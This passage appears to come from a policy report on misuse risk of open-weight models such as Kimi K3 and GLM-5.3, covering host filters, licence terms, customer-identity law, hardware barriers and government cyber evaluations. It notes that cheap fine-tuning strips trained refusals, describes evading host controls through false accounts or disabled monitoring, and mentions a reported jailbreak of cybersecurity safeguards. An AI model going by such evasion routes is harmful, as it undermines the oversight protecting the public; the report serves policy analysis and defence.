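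The effect on biological knowledge matters more for misuse. Agarwal gives K3's score on WMDP-bio as 88.9 per cent, slightly above the 85.0 per cent he measured for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nearly all of those questions went unanswered on Moonshot's own service, so the score must come from the unfiltered set-up. The developer's filter therefore did not keep the same knowledge from customers of another host. However, a high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't mean that K3 could guide someone through making a weapon.

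At Together AI, the main protection was K3's own training, which still led it to refuse 86.5 per cent of unsafe prompts. A few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can remove this protection, and a host with no filter has nothing else to catch a dangerous request as it arrives.

The audit also led to a case of enforcement, though by OpenAI rather than a host of open models. Agarwal was using OpenAI's models for comparison and to grade answers. He sent them the WMDP-bio questions on 6 August and more biology tests on 8 August, and that morning OpenAI revoked his access key for "prohibitive biological use". He searched his logs and found no answer that OpenAI had cut short or refused because of the flag.

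A response that takes two days can still be useful against someone who needs months of help, but it is too slow for someone with an evening of questions. The person OpenAI caught was a safety researcher, whose test questions look much like a misuser's. Providers will find such mistakes hard to avoid without knowing who the customer is.

There is less evidence about the hosts in the policy table. Amazon says that Bedrock automatically rejects and reports known child sexual abuse material. Such systems compare files with a database of material that investigators have already identified, so the same method can't detect a newly written request for an exploit.

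Developers have also been reluctant to describe how they enforce their rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) looked at ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published lists of permitted or forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Those figures are three years old and don't cover independent hosts. To find out what a particular host does today, an assessor would learn more from sending it a few test requests, with permission, than from reading its terms.

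### What the developer's licence adds

A developer can use its licence to make other hosts adopt safeguards. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 contains the most explicit attempt. The permissive MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2 and earlier models, lets anyone use, alter and sell the software. The new licence grants the same rights but adds a condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote in full. It applies when two things are true:

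1. The company using the model, or any of its affiliates, runs a "Model as a Service" business.
2. The company and its affiliates together took in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months.

Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses the model for any commercial purpose. A "Model as a Service" business gives outsiders access to inference or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, this definition excludes products that embed the model in a specific feature and services that only relay requests to models hosted by others.

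Applied to particular companies, the condition works out as follows:

- **Amazon** sells model access through Bedrock and takes in far more than $10 billion a year, so it needs the review.
- **A specialist host** with $500 million in revenue doesn't need it, unless it belongs to a much larger group.
- **A marketplace** that only passes requests to other hosts doesn't need it, however large it grows.
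- **A supermarket chain** with $50 billion in revenue can put GLM-5.3 in its shopping app without a review, provided that no affiliate sells model access.
- **A person who rents a node** and loads the weights doesn't need it either. That person is the one using the model, and the rental company has only supplied a server.

The hardest case is a small host partly owned by a very large company. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", while Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese text. Whether the host needs a review could depend on whether a minority stake makes the two companies affiliates.

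As a protection against misuse, the condition targets the wrong companies. The largest clouds are the most likely to have classifiers and compliance staff, while smaller hosts with neither can offer the model without asking Z.ai. The clause also lets Z.ai decide the scope and method of the review, within reason, and sets no standard for filters, identity checks or logs. A large cloud might decide that a review by a Chinese competitor isn't worth the trouble and not offer GLM-5.3. Its customers could then get the model from a smaller host that Z.ai has never reviewed.

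Moonshot's licence for K3 sets a much lower threshold, so it would reach many more hosts. The next table compares both licences with Meta's July 2024 licence for Llama 3.1.

| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Groups that sell model access and have over $10 billion in revenue in twelve months | Groups that sell model access and have over $20 million in revenue in twelve months | Companies whose products had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out |
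| What they must do | Pass Z.ai's security review | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot | Obtain a licence from Meta |
| Who is exempt | Smaller hosts, relays and products with the model embedded | The same, plus internal use and use through Moonshot or its certified partners | Everyone below the threshold |
| Banned uses | No separate list | None beyond a duty to obey the law | Meta's acceptable-use policy, which covers weapons and malicious code among other things |

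Interconnected, a technology blog, calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore negotiate with most of these platforms and could make a filter a condition of each agreement, though the K3 licence doesn't require it to. The licence also requires companies with very large products to display the name "Kimi K3", which suggests that Moonshot was thinking more about revenue and credit than about misuse.

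Together AI's service is a partial test of this. If Together AI is above the threshold, as most such companies are, it needed an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3. Within two weeks of the weights' release, Agarwal was using K3 there without a filter, although Moonshot's own service had one. Either the agreement didn't require a filter or Together AI hadn't yet added one.

A list of banned uses, like Meta's for Llama 3.1, gives a developer grounds to act against a host or user who ignores it. But the developer has to find out about the violation first, and other hosts don't share their customers' text. Developers are also moving away from the Llama approach. Brand and Lambert report that in 2026 Meta and Google switched to the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such list. The Chinese developer MiniMax, by contrast, released its M3 model under a licence with both a revenue threshold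 and prohibited uses.

Developers can tighten licence terms only for models they have not yet released. Willison notes that Moonshot's July 2025 licence for K2 added one requirement to the MIT terms, to display the model's name. Anyone who has K2 can keep using it on those terms. GLM-5.2 also stays under the MIT licence, as does the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released without the security review.

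Z.ai had more control over GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back while it tested safeguards, giving only selected security partners access to some of the model's abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts that permanent rule with Z.ai's temporary one. Z.ai released the weights eleven days after the announcement. Hugging Face lets developers require people to request access before downloading a model, but Z.ai left that setting off for GLM-5.3, so it has no list of who asked for the files.

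### Whether the controls would hold if every large host used them

Much of the technology for closer supervision already exists. Ansari reviewed twenty controls that could apply while a model is in use and grouped them by whether they monitor what happens, verify what a provider or customer claims, or enforce rules. He rated each on a four-point scale, from technology already in commercial use to an idea with no working version. Fifteen of the twenty have working components in commercial use at a major provider.

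That count is easy to misread because a control gets the top rating if its technical basis is in use somewhere, even if nobody has built the full system that a regulator would need. Ansari drew his evidence from four vendors and treats private copies of open models as a gap in coverage. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. If that pattern held across all twenty, the count of fifteen might be slightly too high, but seven ratings are too few to tell.

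Ansari then considered four roles from which someone might try to defeat the controls (the developer, the company running the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes or builds on it), each at three levels of skill and resources. The controls were adequate only if the company running the model cooperated and the user had low or medium ability. None was adequate against a state running the model itself.

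A user can get around the controls by spreading requests over many false accounts, which defeats rate limits and makes patterns hard to see. OpenRouter forbids customers to open several accounts for this purpose, but it has little to check when a customer provides only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. Stronger identity checks would make false accounts more expensive. A company that runs the model can go further than a user by lying about which model it is serving or switching off the monitoring it has promised.

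Fine-tuning removes controls built into the model, such as its trained refusals. Controls outside the model can survive, because a classifier on the host's server processes text the same way whichever version of K3 produced it. If someone uploads an altered K3 to a host that filters all traffic, the filter may still catch a request that the model no longer refuses. A rented node has no such filter unless the renter installs one.

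## Checking whether the law makes providers identify their customers

American law doesn't generally require companies that host open-weight models or rent out GPUs to verify who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for cloud companies in 2024 but never finalised it. The rules now in force are meant to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, and the broadest one starts to apply only at almost a hundred times as much hardware as a private copy of GLM-5.3 needs. Most identity checks are therefore voluntary, and a customer who dislikes one provider's checks can choose another.

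### A scheme designed for training runs

The best-known proposal for mandatory checks comes from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They want the US government to make computing providers verify their largest customers, as banks already must. Providers would use the chip-hours billed to each customer to work out the total number of calculations the customer had paid for. Customers would have to pass the checks before that total reached roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cutting off anyone who reaches it unchecked.

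The checks are demanding. A company would give the provider proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the nationality, home address and government ID number of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would ask what the computing was for, watch for use that didn't match the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government.

Few customers would have to do any of this. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and they expected the threshold to capture only a handful of models. Someone running Kimi K3 on a rented B300 node at $87 an hour would take about 65 years to spend that much. Egan and Heim also say their scheme covers developing models and excludes inference. However, they mention an arrangement with light checks on every cloud account and full checks only above the threshold, which would reach a person renting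 one node.

They also warn that passing a rule may achieve little by itself. American banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion. Some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports required for cash transactions above $10,000.

### Four roles for a computing provider

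In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe four ways computing providers could help enforce AI rules. They had large developers in mind, but the last column of the table applies each to a single person running K3 on rented GPUs.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible Heim and colleagues think it is | Use against someone renting GPUs to run K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
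| Securing | Protects models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, not against expert attackers | None, because the weights are public |
| Keeping records | Stores account and usage data | Highly feasible | Helps investigators trace the renter after an attack |
| Verifying | Checks identity and the type of computation | Likely feasible for large customers | Can establish who is paying, but not what they ask the model |
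| Enforcing | Cuts off accounts or particular models | Easy for accounts; impossible for models without seeing code or data | Can close the account if someone reports it |

Providers have more reliable data about their hardware than about their customers. Heim and colleagues found that customers can falsify much of the identifying information that providers collect, including names, billing addresses and internet addresses. Customers can hardly alter the record of which GPUs they rented and for how long. That record would expose a secret training run on 10,000 GPUs, but one node running for an evening looks ordinary, whatever the renter is doing with it.

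Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a computing provider, but they note that the same four roles could help governments regulate those companies. These hosts could do more than GPU rental companies because they can withdraw K3 without inspecting anybody's code.

### Why small requests are harder to check

A provider gets plenty of warning of a large training run, because the customer needs thousands of linked GPUs and usually has to negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far above or far below the threshold, with few borderline cases. By contrast, a host selling tokens may have only a few hours between a stranger signing up and getting the output they wanted.

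The amount of computing is also a poorer guide to danger in inference than in training. More computing in training tends to produce a more capable model, but in inference, as Heim and colleagues explain, it indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A volume threshold would therefore have the same weakness as a rate limit, which is that ten questions about a pathogen take no more computing than ten about school biology.

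Customers can also easily split inference among providers, because separate questions to K3 don't depend on each other and each can go to a different host. Dividing a training run among unconnected providers is slow and awkward because its GPUs exchange data constantly. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch customers who split training runs, but American competition law may restrict such sharing. To catch customers who split hosted inference, providers would have to compare far more accounts.

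Identity checks add proportionally more to the cost of small purchases. If an automated check of an identity document costs $2, it would be a negligible addition to the cost of a $50 million training run, and would add about 2 per cent to the $89 that a week of agent work on GLM-5.3 costs through a host. But ten questions cost 23 cents, so the check would cost almost nine times as much as the service.

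Errors also matter more when there are more customers. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified the type of AI model running on a cluster with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake means wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. With 20 large customers, that rate would produce one mistake, which staff could investigate, but with 200,000 customers it would produce 10,000.

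### What American law requires now

The 2024 proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to American providers of infrastructure as a service (servers and storage on which customers run their own software). These companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. They would probably have had to ask every customer for some information to find out which ones were foreign.

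The proposal would very likely not have covered per-token access. It implemented an order President Trump signed in January 2021, which defines the covered services as ones that let the customer run software that is "not predefined". Renting a node and loading K3 onto it fits that definition, but sending questions to a host's copy of K3 doesn't, because the host has already chosen the software. Dedicated deployments are harder to classify, since some let customers load their own altered models.

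BIS received 522 comments on the proposal, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, but never issued a final version. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Trump has since revoked Biden's 2023 order, which was the basis for the proposed requirement to report AI training. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, so a later administration could revive them without starting over.

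BIS has instead addressed the problem through its export rules for chips. In January 2026, it began to consider licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires the Chinese buyer to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. This legal duty to check customers falls on data centres in China that buy American chips under licence.

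A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies getting round chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Until then, the controls largely didn't cover renting out the chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not subject to its export rules. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

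Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the new control works. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that two things are true of the data centre where the chips will go:

1. It provides computing to or for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
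2. The computing it provides to them exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance".

That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759 H200s, or 95 nodes

GLM-5.3 runs on one H200 node and K3 on two. The rule adds together data centres that work as a linked system, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading chips over several buildings. But a Chinese company renting two nodes to run K3 would use only about 2 per cent of the threshold, and use by an American or German individual wouldn't count at all.

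The rule does impose some identity checks. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence" on data-centre customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. Because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" the companies concerned, a large host might also have to count the GPUs that process those companies' requests. It would then need to know which of its business customers had Chinese parent companies, but it still wouldn't need to ask whether any of them was planning an attack.

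The next table compares how far these measures reach.

| Measure | Status | Whom it would check | Reaches someone buying tokens? | Reaches someone renting one node? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | Proposal only | Customers buying enough computing to train GPT-4 | No | No |
| BIS identity checks, 2024 | Never finalised | Foreign customers of US cloud infrastructure | Very likely not | Yes, if foreign |
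| Chip licences for China, January 2026 | Final rule | Remote users of Chinese data centres with licensed chips | Possibly, if the host uses such a data centre | Only in such a data centre |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Companies based in, or owned from, embargoed countries or Macau | Possibly, for large hosts | No, unless the data centre's total for such companies is over the threshold |

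Congress could go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 to close what Introl calls the cloud GPU rental loophole. Like the November rule, the bill targets foreign access to restricted chips.

### The EU, the UK and China

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models and on organisations that use AI in high-risk areas, but it doesn't require model hosts or GPU rental companies to verify their customers' identities. In its 2023 policy paper on AI, the British government warned against "unnecessary regulatory burdens" on companies deploying it, and Egan and Heim expected Britain to be especially sensitive to the cost of an identity scheme.

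China has gone further. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video, and require providers in mainland China to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card. Moonshot's and Z.ai's services for users there should fall under these rules, but an American host of K3 doesn't. The relevant law for a release therefore depends on where its hosts operate. An assessor should look up the current text, because these governments are all still revising their approach to AI.

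### What June 2026 revealed about nationality

A provider may know little about its customers even when it controls the only copy of a model, as shown by the order that made Anthropic switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to an article in Lawfare, the order arrived on the evening of Friday 12 June, after the government raised a possible jailbreak of the models' cybersecurity safeguards. By 12.25 the next morning, Fortune had reported that Anthropic had disabled both models (Kahn, 2026).

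The directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as people abroad. An internet address shows a rough location and a payment card shows a billing country, but neither shows nationality. Nationality is even harder to check for business accounts, because a company may have employees from thirty countries using one account, or may build Claude into an app whose users Anthropic never deals with. Anthropic would have needed a passport or similar document from each user, and it could not have collected those in one evening.

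The directive was also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position. Wiley notes that BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it. Anthropic's customers could use Claude but not download it, so the company had little reason to collect proof of nationality before the directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* now advises AI companies to evaluate whether they need controls to establish customers' nationality.

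This was one order with almost no notice, so it is a harsh test. The November rule gives data centres that already serve the affected companies 90 days to obtain licences, and a provider could collect a lot of paperwork in that time. But the provider has to know in advance which fact the law will require it to check, and intent to misuse a model, unlike nationality, isn't recorded on any document.

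A company hosting K3 could switch the model off as quickly as Anthropic did, but its customers could move to another host. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and promoted it as a model that any business could run regardless of borders. Lawfare calls the release the market's reply, but Z.ai must have prepared it well before the directive, so the shutdown can't have caused it, though it gave Z.ai a selling point.

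### The argument over hosting Chinese models

In 2026, the American debate about large open-weight models turned to whether American companies should host Chinese ones at all. The Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make companies liable for hosting them, according to another Lawfare article. It was also considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need licences to receive American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them sell chips or computing that open models use, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

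The effect of a liability order on misuse would depend on its wording. If a host became liable simply for offering a Chinese model, its safest response would be to drop K3, and it would have no reason to improve its customer checks. Some casual misusers might give up. Others would move to hosts abroad, where American investigators would find it harder to obtain records. If a host were liable only when it failed to verify a customer who then caused harm, it would have a strong reason to check.

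K3's licence requires all but the smaller hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions could make signing it illegal for American companies. The larger hosts, which are most able to afford filters and compliance staff, would then be the first to stop offering the model.

### Where controls could still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the few places that many users must pass through. For a model of K3's size, the chips and the data centres that hold them are obvious candidates. Just Security is more sceptical of controls on the models themselves. It expects that attempts to keep public information from particular people will be porous, and would prefer that developers assess each model's risks before deciding how to release it.

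Checking the identity of customers who rent whole nodes would suit K3 and GLM-5.3 better than either the 2023 scheme or a check on every token customer. The earlier estimates suggest that 2,400 to 40,000 people and organisations run their own copies of node-sized models, while 200,000 to 2 million use hosts. Eight H200s rent for $34 to $55 an hour, so a $2 check would add 4 to 6 per cent to the first hour's bill. The law could define the threshold by the hardware rented, which the rental company already records. The check would also cover many customers who were training small models or running scientific software, but most of them are businesses that could easily identify themselves.

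A node-level rule would raise a privacy problem that Egan and Heim's threshold mostly avoids. Customers who spend $50 million on training are companies, and Heim and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals much more strongly than businesses. A node-level rule would also collect documents from individuals, some of whom rent a private copy because they don't want anyone to know what they ask. The rental company wouldn't have to read their text, but it would hold a list of their names that thieves could steal and governments could demand.

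Small companies would also pay proportionally more. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized businesses, commented on the 2024 proposal (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). If a compliance team cost $400,000 a year, it would take 0.08 per cent of the revenue of a host with $500 million in sales and 8 per cent for one with $5 million. Egan and Heim could call the burden low because only the largest providers can supply a GPT-4-sized training run, but almost any GPU rental company can supply one node. Exempting small companies would solve the cost problem but show misusers where they could rent without being identified.

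The most serious objection is that customers would go abroad. According to Akin Gump, some commenters on the 2024 proposal warned that even well-meaning developers would switch to foreign providers to avoid the checks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told BIS that checks by American providers alone wouldn't achieve the broader goal, because BIS has no jurisdiction over foreign providers, and recommended common requirements with allies. Customers can move inference abroad faster than training, because opening an account with a foreign host takes a few minutes, while a training project needs thousands of free GPUs.

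Chip licences partly solve the problem because they let the United States set conditions for data centres it can't regulate directly. Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that the threat of withholding chips could enforce an international identity scheme, and the January 2026 rule already attaches customer checks to chip sales. The November rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current holder wasn't part of the original sale. BIS could use the same method to require checks on anyone renting a node, but it would have to find out whether thousands of data centres were complying. Licences also wouldn't let it enforce checks at data centres that run on Chinese chips.

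## Estimating how long the hardware barrier lasts

Filters, bans and identity checks lose most of their effect once people can get the same abilities from hardware they already own. This could happen because today's large model becomes cheap to run, or because somebody releases a much smaller model that does the same things. For most abilities, the smaller model should arrive years before the large one becomes cheap to run.

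### Why a smaller model usually comes first

GLM-5.3 needs 400 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight. The memory of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from 24 GB (the RTX 4090) to 32 GB (the RTX 5090) in a little over two years. If every generation added another third, GLM-5.3 would fit on one card after nine generations, or about twenty years. Kimi K3 would fit after about thirty years.

Falling prices would shorten the hardware barrier, but it would still last for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that hardware costs fall about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the four linked DGX Sparks that can hold GLM-5.3, which cost about $25,000, would take about six and a half years to fall to $2,500, the price of a gaming card.

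Models have improved much faster than hardware. The same index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A 30 per cent annual fall in hardware costs would only have halved the price over that period. Most of the rest of the drop must have come from more efficient models, better serving software and price competition.

Developers have mostly made efficient small models by training new ones with better data and methods, rather than by shrinking large ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that pruning (deleting parameters) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) usually produced models with less ability per parameter than the original.

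Distillation has since worked better for reasoning. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, correctly answered 47 per cent of the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Four months later, a version of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model scored 62 per cent. A large open model can therefore help lower its own hardware barrier, because anyone who can run it can train a smaller model on its answers.

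### Epoch AI's one-GPU comparison

In August 2025, Epoch published the most detailed estimate of how far models that run on a single gaming GPU trail the best models of any kind. It first calculated how large a model the card could hold, assuming 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 gibibytes for the attention state of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 gibibytes of overhead. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

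Epoch then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models within those limits and another to the best models overall, and measured the average time between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general-knowledge and reasoning questions | 7.3 months |
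| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, is a typical case. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, the only one of the four measures without a fixed set of questions, gave by far the longest lag, which fits this warning.

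The 40-billion-parameter limit is also on the high side for models that reason at length. Epoch notes that a 20,000-token answer would raise the attention state to 15 gibibytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters. With DeepSeek-V3's compressed attention state, though, the original 6.6 gibibytes would hold about 100,000 tokens.

*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work up to November 2026, has no newer version of the one-GPU comparison, but Epoch AI's general index of model ability allows a rough update. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 on this index. The best model overall had reached 144.6 in March 2025, so the lag was about eleven months. This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range for the small model's score spans ten points, while the best score rises by about 14 points a year.

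The hardware barrier lasts from when a large open model gains an ability until a small one does. Epoch found that the best open models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Subtracting that from the eleven-month lag behind the frontier leaves a barrier of seven months. The index scores of individual models support this estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which takes 118 GB at 4 bits, scored 145.8 in July 2025, seven months before the 35-billion-parameter model came close.

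Gomes saw the Qwen3.5 family as a sign that the assumption that only large actors could make real use of open-weight models "is eroding", citing its official instructions and quantized copies for running the models locally. These show that the models are easy to run, but not that they can do what large ones do. Epoch's index gives some evidence that they can, because GLM-5, with about 744 billion parameters, scored only 1.7 points more than the 35-billion-parameter model released two weeks later.

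Gomes would respond by building verification into AI chips so that regulators could check what the chips run. He accepts that older hardware is a problem for this plan. The plan would not affect the gaming cards already in people's homes.

### How fast ability per parameter grows

Xiao and colleagues proposed a general rate for this shrinking, which they called the densing law. They defined a model's density as follows:

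> density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

A 7-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 28-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. To build the reference scale, Xiao and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and measured their error in predicting correct answers. They then used larger published models to link that error to benchmark scores.

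They applied this scale to 29 open models released since 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density rose exponentially:

> ln(highest density) = 0.007 × days + constant

Density therefore doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months, which means the number of parameters needed for a given score halved in that time. According to Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, the later journal version covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

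The law describes the record-holders on a few tests, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on which tests they use. Their largest reference model had under a billion parameters, so they had to extrapolate far beyond it to estimate the effective sizes of big models. They also tested base models, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant or agent. Several of the researchers work at ModelBest, and Tsinghua University says the team has released a series of small models for phones and similar devices, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

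The rate seems to vary with the task. Osman compared Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, with Qwen 3.6 27B, released two to three months later. The smaller model did better on some coding tests, with about a fifteenth of the parameters. Under the law, that reduction should have taken nearly 14 months. The larger model still did better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released within weeks of each other, offer a closer comparison. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and Flash has 320 billion, a difference of 1.2 halvings, so under the law Flash should be about four months behind. Z.ai held back only the larger model's weights for safety testing, so it probably considered Flash less dangerous. But that is a company's judgement of its own product, and running the same exploit tests on both models would give much better evidence.

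Even a perfect match would help few home users, because Flash needs five times the memory of an RTX 5090.

### What makes the barrier last longer

The largest open models have grown from Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters in July 2024 to K3's 2.8 trillion in July 2026, doubling about every 8.6 months. Under the densing law, each doubling adds 3.5 months to the wait for an equally capable model that runs on one card. That wait would be 12 months for a model of Llama 3.1's size and 21 months for one of K3's.

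In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that large models also have general abilities that benchmarks miss. He thinks open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed models, and that K3's scores may partly reflect tuning to tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Epoch gives a similar warning about small models.

Basing the estimate on the largest model can overstate how long the hardware barrier will last. GLM-5.3 matched K3's general score with about a quarter of the parameters, so an assessor should start from the smallest model known to have the ability in question.

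Hardware prices have recently risen instead of falling 30 per cent a year. Memory chips are scarce, and the price of renting an H200 rose by more than half between September and late November 2026. Osman says that even the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, now sells for more than its launch price. The shortage will make it longer before people can afford to run K3 at home. It matters less for small models, because many people already own a suitable card. Osman's 3090, for example, once ran Llama 2 and now runs 27-billion-parameter Qwen models.

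Factual knowledge may be the most durable part of the barrier. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year an institution was founded or what a little-known researcher works on. A model must have stored these facts to answer correctly, because it can't work them out by reasoning.

Li compared 100 open models and found no clear improvement in recall over time at a given size. The densing law predicted a monthly gain of 0.0129 in his statistical model, but the measured gain was 0.0013, too small to distinguish from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted knowledge better than the active count did.

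According to earlier research cited by Li, a model can store 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a 40-billion-parameter model can hold 10 to 20 GB of facts and K3 can hold 700 to 1,400 GB. The difference should matter for misuse that needs broad, obscure knowledge, as some biological weapons work might.

But someone interested in a single field doesn't need K3's breadth. The field's main textbooks and papers would fill only a small part of 10 GB, so a developer could train a small model on them, and a user could give the model a search tool. Li's questions also test isolated facts, and nobody knows whether the same results hold for practical laboratory knowledge.

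### Whether hacking skills follow the same pattern

Hacking is the harmful ability with the best evidence. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined K3 in July 2026. The next table gives the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder.

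| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in code execution | — | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | — | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 (two best models) |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

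The network attack test simulates a company with about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3's one complete run shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if given a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either test. The American models had their system-level safeguards switched off, so their figures measure ability rather than what the public can get from them.

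K3's weakness at writing exploits gave only brief protection. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These results are Z.ai's own, but its figure of 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 is almost the same as the government testers' figure.

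KrASIA reports that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use the same base model, so the score more than doubled in two months with no increase in parameters. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer could give a small model similar practice, so exploit skill might spread to small models faster than the densing law predicts. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 is still better at finding flaws than at exploiting them deeply or carrying out complete attacks.

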